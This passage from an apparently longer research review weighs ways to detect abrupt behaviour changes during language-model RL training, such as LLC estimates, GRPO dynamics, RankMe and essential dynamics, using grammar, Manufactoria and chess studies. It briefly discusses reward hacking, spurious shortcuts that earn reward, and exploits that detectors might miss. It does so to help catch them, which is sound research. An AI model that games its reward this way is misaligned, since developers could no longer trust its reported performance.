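A learned value function, which Elliott and colleagues suggest as a substitute for regret, could reduce the number of rollouts or make them shorter. The safer use is to predict the reward from the prompt alone and subtract the prediction from the actual reward. If the predictions explained half the variance in reward, 14,000 rollouts would give as precise an estimate as 28,000 would without them, and the subtraction would add no bias. A researcher could also stop each response after 100 tokens and use the value function to predict the final reward, which would cut generation tenfold for 1,000-token responses. But a value function trained on the checkpoint's responses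 predicts the reward that would result if the checkpoint's policy finished the answer, so the estimate would miss any damage that affected only the later tokens.

Dropping the reward and measuring a loss on fixed text would save much more. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) reports 510 interpretable clusters found with susceptibilities in Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters. Each cluster groups text patterns to which the model responds similarly. About half matched features from sparse autoencoders, a common tool for finding interpretable structure in a model's activations. The clusters remained coherent when measured with susceptibilities from models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

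Wang and colleagues went further with their nine-billion-parameter reward model. Its loss for a pair of responses is

−log σ(r⁺ − r⁻),

where r⁺ and r⁻ are its scores for the preferred and the rejected response, and σ is here the logistic function. This loss keeps growing as the model gets a pair more wrong, so even a badly damaged model gets a strong gradient. Every perturbed model also sees the same pairs. The size of a language model is therefore probably less of an obstacle than the need for new rollouts.

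Using fixed text weakens the connection to what RL is optimising. Elliott and colleagues point out that susceptibilities can track other quantities, such as activations or action probabilities. But the results would then lose their close link to the geometry of the regret landscape, and so to the theory's account of which policies a Bayesian learner prefers.

Another way to save compute is to perturb only a few weights and estimate a refined LLC. This makes the sampler less likely to break the model, but it doesn't reduce the noise in the rewards. A single component has a smaller LLC than the whole network, so the same absolute error is a larger relative error. In the earlier example, measuring a refined LLC of 3 to within 10% would take about 2.8 million rollouts for each of the two averages.

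Combining refined LLCs with stored responses looks like the most promising way to keep the reward in the measurement. If perturbing one layer reduced σ from 0.05 to 0.01, the effective sample for 4,000-token responses would rise from 0.005% to 67%. Using the same responses for the checkpoint and the perturbed model would also cancel much of the random variation in reward. With 1,000-token responses and σ = 0.01, a researcher would need about a tenth as many responses as with separate samples.

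The main weakness of measuring one component at a time is that it can miss behaviour that several components share. In Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues found that removing all eight attention heads in the first layer together did far more damage than the total from removing each one separately. Over training, changes in the heads' summed curvature correlated with the summed effects of removing each head (0.71) but not with the effect of removing all eight together (0.03).

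One can also skip the sampler and calculate the curvature of the loss directly, as Ji and colleagues did with their KL loss. Where the predictions stayed nearly the same, the next correction to the curvature-based estimate was typically 0.032% of the estimate, so curvature alone is a good approximation for small perturbations of that model. But it missed most of the stage boundaries in Hoogland and colleagues' regression model.

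Measuring fewer checkpoints reduces the compute needed proportionally. In a run of 1,000 steps, a researcher could measure every 100 steps, then every 10 steps within the interval that changed most. That takes 20 measurements, compared with 101 for measuring every 10 steps throughout. This approach works only after the run has finished, and the first pass could miss a brief rise and fall, such as the peak in the gridworld agent's LLCs at the start of phase 3.

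The simplest way to reduce compute is to choose a task with short answers. Responses of 100 tokens would cut compute tenfold, and with σ = 0.05 the effective sample size would be 78% of the number of stored responses. But such a study could not detect changes in how a model reasons over thousands of tokens.

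## Language-model RL runs in which behaviour changed abruptly

Researchers can only test a detector properly on runs where they already know what changed and when. Most language-model runs are poorly suited because nobody can check every step of a long solution written in ordinary language. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) introduces a task in which a program can check every step, and records how a small model's methods changed over thousands of GRPO iterations.

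### A grammar with checkable steps

Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on strings of letters. Its dimensions imply about 38 million parameters. The strings follow a grammar of 20 letters, in which each letter can expand into one of up to three longer strings. No two expansions are the same, so each can be reversed in only one way. For example, if a expands to qs, q to nd and s to iq, then ndiq contracts to qiq, then to qs and finally to a. The training data consisted of random chains of single expansions and contractions.

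For the RL stage, they expanded a target letter several times and rewarded the model for contracting the result back to the target within 256 tokens. At difficulty 1, a solution that applies one rule at a time fits within this limit. At difficulty 2, such a solution is one step too long, and each further level adds another step. Training used difficulties 1 to 3, and the tests went up to 5. The reward is 1 if the answer has the right format and ends with the target letter, so a model could also earn it with steps that break the grammar.

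Abdulsalam and colleagues sorted the model's contractions into four kinds. A primitive contraction applies one rule. A macro contraction combines successive rules, for example by replacing nds directly with a. A parallel contraction applies independent rules at once, for example by turning ndiq into qs. A spurious contraction is one that fits none of these three kinds.

The pretraining data contained only primitive steps. The pretrained model solved none of the 32 test problems at difficulties 4 and 5 in 1,024 attempts per problem. These 32,768 failures suggest that its success rate was at most about 0.009%, though not necessarily zero. After RL, the model could reliably solve problems of this kind within 16 attempts.

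### When the shortcuts appeared

Most contractions in the early successful answers were primitive. Macro contractions began to increase around iteration 5,000 and overtook primitive ones around iteration 12,500. Parallel contractions became common later. The model found new macro rules throughout training, most rapidly around iteration 10,000. By the end, most of its macro contractions reused rules it had found earlier.

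Abdulsalam and colleagues call this a phase transition in the model's solutions, but it was more delayed than sudden, since 7,500 iterations passed between the first increase and the crossover. The slow change makes the run more useful for testing early warning. Nobody could count macros in an ordinary run, so even a signal at iteration 5,000 would be useful, because it would come well before the new method dominated.

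GRPO's comparison of responses within a group helps explain both the delay and the choice of shortcuts. Suppose s of the N responses to a prompt succeed, and a particular kind of step appears in a of the successes and b of the failures. Leaving aside clipping and the KL penalty, the update makes that step more common if

a/s − b/(N − s)

is positive. The researchers used groups of four. If two responses succeed, a macro that appears in one success and no failures scores 1/2, so it becomes more common. A spurious step that appears in one success and both failures scores −1/2, so it becomes less common. A macro can gain only from groups that contain it. Few groups do while it is rare, so its growth speeds up as it spreads.

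The researchers also trained models by rejection fine-tuning, which discards failed responses and trains the model to imitate successful ones. Because the loss has no term for failures, the model copies spurious steps along with useful ones. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster than GRPO at first but then levelled off, and a large share of its shortcuts remained spurious. These runs could show whether a detector responds differently to valid and spurious shortcuts, which matters for safety because both can earn the reward.

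In other runs, macros never reliably became common when the pretraining data contained few contractions in a row. Increasing the total number of contractions without chaining them made little difference. If a detector reported the same transition in these runs, it would be a false alarm.

Measuring the LLC would also take much less compute because the model is small and its answers are short. At the accelerator speed assumed earlier, generating 400,000 responses and calculating their gradients would take about two and a half minutes per checkpoint, compared with 4.4 hours for the billion-parameter example. Even with the gridworld study's much larger number of samples, the measurement would take about 16 hours. Abdulsalam and colleagues plan to release their code once the paper is accepted. Until then, other researchers would have to rebuild the runs from the published settings.

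They repeated the main experiment on simplifying logical circuits with Qwen3-4B, an open language model with about four billion parameters. They replaced the names of the logic gates with arbitrary tokens and used supervised training to teach the model to remove one gate at a time. After this training, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fitted the token limit, but rarely solved longer ones even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it was tested on 40 circuits at each of four increasing levels of difficulty and solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of them within 16 attempts. All of these solutions used at least one valid macro.

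Variable names changed from problem to problem, so Qwen3-4B could not have memorised the macros as fixed strings. In 7 of 9 circuits, it also correctly applied a macro that training had never required, but it never used a structurally different macro in the 11 circuits where that would have helped. This is good evidence that the effect is not confined to tiny models. But the researchers compared the model only before and after GRPO, so the results cannot yet show whether a detector gets the timing right.

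### Hundreds of steps near zero

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports a much sharper change. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B to write programs for puzzles based on Manufactoria, a game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented both the programming syntax and the puzzles, so the model could not have seen solutions during pretraining. In the main puzzle family, a program must accept tapes that contain a given sequence of colours. The original model solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

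GRPO with an all-or-nothing reward made no progress, because every response failed, which made every advantage zero. Sun and colleagues therefore first trained with a reward equal to the share of test cases a program passed, which produced a few complete solutions. After they switched to the all-or-nothing reward, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then climbed abruptly to nearly 100%.

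In another experiment, the model learned to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. It trained on the all-or-nothing reward from the start, and its success rate jumped to about 70% near step 200. On a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, the success rate stayed at zero even with partial credit.

A shortage of successful examples probably explains much of the plateau. Each step used 768 responses, so at a success rate of 0.1% the average step contained fewer than one success. When Sun and colleagues stored successful responses and reused them in later steps, the jump came earlier, which supports this explanation, but the final approach to full accuracy was slower.

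The switch between rewards changes the regret function, so a researcher should use the same reward for every LLC measurement, or a loss that does not depend on the reward.

### Smooth averages can hide local changes

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, found no comparable jump in chess. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then fine-tuned them on reasoning written as chess moves. Finally, they trained the models on puzzles with GRPO, giving a reward only if every move was correct.

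Over the range studied, each tenfold increase in RL compute raised the first-attempt success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Models pretrained on more tokens gained more from each tenfold increase (r = 0.84), so the speed of improvement under RL partly reflects pretraining.

Changes in individual positions were less uniform. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves the model already favoured. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three choices, and sometimes strengthened a wrong move. An average over many puzzles can rise smoothly even if the model learns each one abruptly at a different time. Sun and colleagues recommend tracking the hardest problems separately for a similar reason.

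### A plateau and a jump on one smooth slope

Even a sharp jump in reward on a single problem is weak evidence of a phase transition. The simplest possible policy can produce one. Suppose the policy chooses between a correct action with reward 1 and a wrong action with reward 0. As in the earlier example of a damaged model, a single score z sets the probability p of the correct action, and expected reward has a slope of p(1 − p). If training follows this gradient in very small steps, z changes at the rate p(1 − p). Multiplying by the slope again gives the rate at which the success rate changes:

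dp/dt = p²(1 − p)².

When p is small, this is roughly p², so a success rate ten times lower improves a hundred times more slowly. The table shows how long each part of the increase in p takes. The last two columns apply GRPO's division by the standard deviation but leave out clipping, the KL penalty and random variation between batches. The time unit depends on the learning rate.

| Success rate | Expected reward | GRPO, very large groups | GRPO, groups of 16 |
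|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 905 | 43 | 236 |
| 1% to 10% | 95 | 14 | 27 |
| 10% to 90% | 27 | 11 | 11 |

A run that follows the gradient of expected reward from a success rate of 0.1% takes about 1,000 time units to reach 10%, then another 27 to reach 90%. On a plot, this looks like a long plateau followed by a jump. But expected reward always increases with z, so there is no local optimum where training could get stuck, and no second solution.

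The plateau partly reflects the choice of scale. In log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), more than half of the change from a 0.1% to a 90% success rate happens before the rate reaches 10%. Plotting the log-odds of success would show progress that an ordinary reward curve hides, given enough rollouts to estimate a low success rate.

Suk and Duan (2026), in *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*, derive the same slowdown for language models. For a prompt with success rate J, they write the gradient of expected reward as

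∇J = J(1 − J)(g⁺ − g⁻),

where g⁺ is the average gradient of log-probability over correct responses and g⁻ is the average over incorrect ones. They call the difference g⁺ − g⁻ the gradient gap. It shows how the parameters should change to favour correct responses, while the factor J(1 − J) makes the update small when success is rare. In the two-action example the gap is always 1, so this factor accounts for the whole plateau.

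GRPO's division by the standard deviation replaces J(1 − J) with its square root, which greatly shortens the plateau in the third column of the table. This only works if groups are large enough to contain both correct and incorrect responses. With 16 responses and a very low success rate, most groups contain no success and nearly all the rest contain exactly one. The division then multiplies the average update by about 3.9 (the square root of 15) regardless of the success rate, so the plateau is long again.

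Training on tasks of mixed difficulty can produce several such jumps. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) studies tasks that require different numbers of steps. It proves that, when adjacent difficulty levels are far apart, the model masters one level, earns almost no reward on the next for a long time, and then masters it quickly. Large gaps in task difficulty can therefore produce jumps that resemble developmental stages.

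### Curves produced by the optimiser

*Predictable GRPO* (Ghosh, Nimmaturi et al., 2026) offers another explanation for a slow start followed by a rapid rise. It assumes that the expected reward alone is enough to describe how the policy changes. Under this assumption, the reward near its final value behaves like a weight on a spring with friction. Momentum in the optimiser, which carries part of each update into the next, acts as inertia. Generating responses with an outdated copy of the policy reduces the friction, and smaller groups of responses mainly add noise.

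They fitted one version of this model to GRPO runs on grade-school mathematics with three language models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The formula is

R(t) = R∞ − (R∞ − R₀)(1 + ωt)e^(−ωt),

where R₀ is the initial reward, R∞ is the final reward and ω sets the speed. It accounted for at least 91% of the variance in every training curve, after averaging over two runs. Since the formula has three adjustable constants and the curves are simple, this is better evidence about their shape than about its cause. Ghosh and colleagues also say that friction dominated in these runs, in which case the inertia should have disappeared almost immediately.

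The formula cannot explain the plateau that Sun and colleagues observed. It predicts that the reward takes almost nine times as long to go from 10% to 90% of its total gain as from 1% to 10%. With a typical momentum setting of 0.9 and no delay in updating the sampling policy, the effect of inertia fades over about ten steps, not hundreds. The two-action example explains a long plateau much better because it includes the weak gradient far from the final policy.

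Ghosh and colleagues' model is more useful for identifying sudden changes caused by training settings. They tested it exactly on a softmax policy with eight possible responses. When they updated the sampling policy less often, without changing the task or the reward function, the reward began to overshoot its final value and oscillate.

Suk and Duan show that updates that are too large can also cause a collapse. They construct a problem in which every update points in a direction that initially improves the policy, but steps that are too large lower the success rate each time until it approaches zero. With small enough steps, the success rate converges to 100%. A researcher who sees performance collapse should therefore check the learning rate before concluding that the model has moved to a different solution.

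Ghosh and colleagues also suggest measurements to distinguish between causes of a flat reward curve. If most groups contain only successes or only failures, the model can no longer learn much from the reward. If the training reward keeps approaching its maximum while the reward on held-out problems lags behind, the model may be exploiting features of the training task. They call this gap a sign of reward hacking, though ordinary overfitting could also produce it.

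### Telling a slow climb from a change of solution

*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists several explanations for plateaus and sudden changes in neural networks, including singular learning theory, a switch to a mode of training in which internal features change more, and the learning of separate skills in order of frequency. An LLC measurement would be most useful if it could distinguish slow progress along one slope from the replacement of one solution by another.

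In the two-action policy, an LLC estimate based on regret would dip and recover during a slow climb in success rate. With nβ and the pull towards the checkpoint both set to 100, the estimate would be close to 0 at a success rate of 0.1%, about −6 at 50% and close to 0 again at 99%. It dips because the sampler finds better parameters further up the slope. A detector that flagged any sharp movement in the estimate would report a transition, although there is only one solution.

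If one solution replaced another, the LLC should settle at a different level after the change, and the gradient should be small both before and after it. In the grammar run, a researcher could test this by comparing checkpoints from before iteration 5,000 with those from the end of training. A lasting difference in a regret-based estimate would still be ambiguous, because a low success rate limits how high that estimate can go. The KL loss that Ji and colleagues used would avoid this problem. A move to a new level in the LLC estimated with this loss, as macros spread, would be better evidence that the network had reorganised.

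A researcher could use the gradient gap to check why progress is slow during the plateau, without needing perturbed copies of the model. They would estimate the gradient of expected reward during the plateau and divide it by J(1 − J). If the gap stayed large, the rarity of success would explain the slow progress. If the gap was close to zero, the parameters might be near a stationary point, as in the n-gram transformers. The check would need many rollouts, because at a success rate of 0.1%, collecting 1,000 correct responses takes about a million attempts.

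In the grammar experiment, 40% of the training problems were too long for a solution made only of primitive steps. If researchers cut this share to 10%, both the free-energy formula and the slow-climb explanation predict a later transition, so a change in timing would not distinguish between them. The free-energy formula predicts the delay because macros would reduce the average regret by less, and the slow-climb explanation predicts it because fewer problems would reward macros.

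Comparing the two solutions directly would be more informative. The Bayesian explanation holds only if the macro-based solution has lower regret and a higher LLC than the primitive one. If it had both lower regret and a lower LLC, a Bayesian learner would generally favour it from the start. Macros would then have taken thousands of iterations to spread because GRPO took that long to find and reinforce them.

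## Tracking activations and outputs instead of the landscape

Estimating the LLC takes a lot of computation because the sampler evaluates many perturbed copies of the model at every checkpoint. Running each checkpoint once on a fixed set of texts and recording its activations or outputs takes less. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tracked activations through pretraining and post-training, including a stage of RL with verifiable rewards.

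### How widely the activations spread

For each text, Li and colleagues recorded the last layer's activations at the final token, which the model uses to predict what comes next. Each text then becomes a point in a space with as many dimensions as there are activations. Let pᵢ be the share of the points' variance along their i-th principal direction. The first measure, RankMe, is

RankMe = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

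RankMe gives an effective number of directions in use. If four directions have equal variance, RankMe is 4. If one has 70% of the variance and three have 10% each, it is about 2.6. The second measure, αReQ, is the exponent α in a power law where the i-th largest variance is proportional to i^(−α). With α = 1, the tenth direction has a tenth of the first one's variance, and with α = 2 it has a hundredth. When the activations concentrate in fewer directions, RankMe falls and αReQ rises.

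The texts were 15,000 sequences of up to 512 tokens from FineWeb, a public collection of web text. At the accelerator speed assumed earlier, running these texts through one checkpoint of an eight-billion-parameter model would take about ten minutes.

Unlike the LLC, RankMe has the disadvantage of depending on the scale of the activations. If a model's activations vary equally along four directions, doubling them along one direction and halving the matching weights in the next layer would leave every prediction and the LLC unchanged, but RankMe would fall from 4 to about 3.2.

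### Three phases in pretraining

Li and colleagues studied OLMo-2 models with one and seven billion parameters and Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion. The loss fell almost steadily during pretraining, but RankMe changed direction twice. In a short "warmup" phase, the activations collapsed onto a few directions. In the "entropy-seeking" phase, RankMe grew two- to threefold, and the models' predictions came to match the frequencies of short token sequences in the training data. In the "compression-seeking" phase, RankMe fell again. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, came in this phase.

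Li and colleagues reproduced the phases in a simplified linear model trained by gradient descent. Common tokens separated from one another first, and rarer tokens then had to reuse the strongest directions. The contraction disappeared when all tokens were equally common or when the model had enough dimensions for all of them. The phases therefore do not require a Bayesian transition. This explanation depends on next-token training, so it does not account for what happens under RL.

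### Expansion, then contraction

The post-training results come from Tülu 3.1, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built from the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Ai2 trained the model first on example responses (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), then on pairs of preferred and rejected responses (direct preference optimization, or DPO), and finally with RL, using GRPO with verifiable rewards. RankMe rose steadily during the first two stages and fell steadily during RL.

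Li and colleagues suggest that RL concentrates the model on rewarded behaviour and narrows its search for solutions. On AMC-23, a set of competition mathematics problems, the model after 2,400 RL steps did better than the DPO model with 16 attempts per problem but worse with 256. A few rare successes can cause such a reversal. If a model solves a problem in 4 of 512 samples, a random 16 of those samples include a success 12% of the time, and a random 256 do so 94% of the time. RL can therefore raise the 16-attempt score by making common solutions more reliable and lower the 256-attempt score by eliminating rare ones.

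Li and colleagues acknowledge that the link between RankMe and this narrowing is only a correlation. RankMe is also a poor guide to whether behaviour is improving. The model card for Ai2's *Llama-3.1-Tulu-3.1-8B* gives average scores across six safety tests. The average fell from 93.1 to 87.2 between SFT and DPO, while RankMe rose, and then to 81.2 between DPO and the final model, while RankMe fell.

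### No transition within the RL stage

Li and colleagues do not say how many RL checkpoints they measured. They used intermediate ones and describe the decrease as monotonic, so the result is more than a before-and-after comparison. Many checkpoints may have been available, because Ai2's published training command saves one every 40 steps, or 60 over 2,400 steps.

But Li and colleagues report a steady decrease within the RL stage, with no plateau, jump or reversal that would mark a transition. The only change of direction came when the developers switched from DPO to RL, a boundary they already knew about. The evidence also comes from a single training run. Li and colleagues estimated measurement error by repeating the analysis on different subsets of text, but they could not repeat the training with other random seeds.

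The measurement may also have missed transitions because it used general web text, which is unlikely to reveal a new way of solving mathematics problems. Repeating it on mathematics prompts at every saved checkpoint would be a better way to look for transitions.

### Essential dynamics on an RL run

Essential dynamics, which applies PCA to a model's outputs across checkpoints, would follow the policy more directly. A researcher would first choose a set of prompts and write or sample a continuation for each. Every checkpoint would then process the same texts, and the researcher would record the log-probability of each token in the continuations:

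aₜ = [ log πₜ(token 1), log πₜ(token 2), … ].

Here πₜ is the policy at checkpoint t, and each probability is conditional on the prompt and the preceding tokens. With 200 continuations of 500 tokens each, every checkpoint becomes a point with 100,000 coordinates. PCA, smoothing and the search for turning points would then be the same as in the supervised studies.

The model generates nothing during the measurement, so there are no noisy reward gradients, and the test stays the same as the model's responses shift. At the same assumed speed, the forward passes for a billion-parameter model would take about a second per checkpoint, while a regret-based LLC estimate would take at least several hours.

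The main decision is which continuations to use. For the grammar run, a good set would include solutions that apply one rule at a time, solutions with macros and solutions with spurious steps. As macros spread, the log-probabilities of the macro solutions should rise. Even a set without macros might show the change, since any probability a new kind of step gains has to come from the old ones. However, the method would miss a new behaviour that arises only in situations the fixed texts never reach. If the researcher later discovers such a behaviour, they can add examples of it and re-evaluate all the saved checkpoints.

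Carroll and colleagues found that their curves were fairly stable with 16 or more input sequences, but all their inputs were linear regression problems. A language model's prompts vary much more, so it would help to group them by type and draw a separate curve for each group. This would also fit Hoogland and colleagues' working hypothesis that, at a stage boundary, part of the model is at a critical point for part of the data.

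The spacing of checkpoints also matters. Carroll and colleagues obtained similar curves using only logarithmically spaced checkpoints, which are dense early in training and sparse later. That spacing would work poorly for an RL run if the change came late. In the grammar run, for example, only one power-of-two checkpoint, at iteration 8,192, would fall between the first increase in macros and the point where they became the most common kind of step.

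### False turning points

A path can turn without any change of solution. In the two-action policy from the previous section, the success rate p rises along a single slope, and the outputs are log p and log(1 − p). Nearly all the movement is in log p when p is small and in log(1 − p) when p is close to 1. As p rises from 1% to 99%, the path turns by 89 degrees, bending most sharply at 50%. Hoogland and colleagues' method would count this as a turning point, although the policy has only been improving at one task.

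For this policy, plotting the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), straightens the path. There is no exact fix when there are many possible tokens, but a bend that disappears when plotted in log-odds is less trustworthy. Log-probabilities also give too much weight to very unlikely tokens. A fall from one in a million to one in a billion changes a token's log-probability by 6.9, while a rise from 10% to 90% changes it by only 2.2. Setting a floor on the probabilities would limit this effect.

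Random drift can also produce false turns. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that PCA puts most of a long random walk's variance in its first few components. Projected onto these components, the walk traces Lissajous curves, which combine regular oscillations. The first two components form a parabola that turns halfway through the walk, even though nothing special happens there.

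For such a walk, the k-th component explains 6/(π²k²) of the variance, so the first three explain about 61%, 15% and 7%. In Hoogland and colleagues' language model, they explained 56%, 15% and 7%. The high share of variance explained is therefore no evidence of structure, although the nearby LLC stage boundaries still support the model's turning points. Hoogland and colleagues also require a turning point to appear in every two-dimensional view, which rules out some false ones. This requirement would exclude the tip of the parabola, because the curve drawn from the first and third components has no bend at that moment, but it would not exclude the bend in the two-action policy, which has only one view.

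A researcher could estimate how often drift produces convincing turns by shuffling the changes between successive checkpoints, adding them up in the new order and repeating the PCA. Shuffling keeps the path's endpoints and steps but removes any stages. Turns that appear just as often in shuffled paths are not worth investigating.

The opposite risk is that the leading components leave out the change that matters. If a model learned an exploit that affected only 2 of the 200 continuations, the change might add little to the total variance. Li and colleagues found something similar in Pythia-1B's activations. Keeping only the ten strongest directions reduced the model's accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, from 83.8% to 22.5%, while removing only those ten resulted in 84.9% accuracy.

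### The nearest study of an RL run

No published study appears to have applied essential dynamics to a language model's outputs during RL. Wei, Zhu and colleagues did something similar with weights. They trained three Qwen models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO for 500 steps on mathematics problems. They subtracted the initial weights from those at each checkpoint and applied singular value decomposition, which is closely related to PCA, to the differences. A few directions captured most of the change, so they asked whether early checkpoints could predict later ones.

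This regularity is less surprising than it seems, because in a long random walk measured from its starting point, the first direction alone would account for about 81% of the total squared change. Successfully predicting later training from its earlier course would be better evidence that the run follows a simple path. Prediction error could also serve as a detector that needs little compute, because a sudden increase would show that training had departed from that course.

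### Signals that trainers already record

Most RL runs already log the reward, the KL divergence from the reference model, the average response length and the entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. These take almost no extra computation, so any new instrument has to be compared with them. The table shows how each is likely to change as macros spread in the grammar run, for problems of fixed difficulty.

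| Signal | Likely change as macros spread | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Rises, because longer problems fit within the token limit | More accurate primitive steps |
| Response length | Falls | Spurious steps, or giving up early |
| Entropy | Rises while old and new steps compete, then falls | A general change in confidence |
| KL from the reference | Rises, because the pretraining data had no macros | Almost any change in the policy |

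Someone watching all four might notice the new method without knowing what it was. If length fell while reward rose, that would be a good reason to read some responses. But averages over all prompts would hardly move if only a few prompts were affected. Essential dynamics could help in that case because it keeps each token separate until the PCA.

### What the LLC would have to add

To justify the compute it takes, the LLC should detect changes earlier than the routine signals and essential dynamics do, or catch changes they miss. A fair test would use several runs with known transition times and others with no transition. Researchers would set each detector's threshold on some of the runs so that all the detectors had the same false-alarm rate, then compare warning times on the rest. The grammar runs would suit this test well.

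The comparison should include other uses of the same computation. In the billion-parameter example, one LLC estimate with 400,000 responses took about 4.4 hours, mostly to compute gradients. Only generating responses would produce about 1.6 million of them in the same time. A behaviour that occurred once in 10,000 responses would appear about 160 times in that sample, so a developer who knew what to look for would do better to test for it directly.

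The LLC is most likely to be useful when a model changes internally but its outputs stay nearly the same, as happened in the gridworld agent late in training. Reward, entropy, KL and essential dynamics all depend on the policy's outputs, so they would have shown little of this change. RankMe might have detected it with much less compute, but nobody has compared RankMe and the LLC on that agent.

Even then, a developer needs to know whether the hidden change matters. They could find out by collecting pairs of checkpoints that have different LLCs but match on all the signals that take less compute to measure, then testing both on unfamiliar prompts. If the LLC reliably predicted which checkpoint would behave worse, it would provide information that the other signals lacked.
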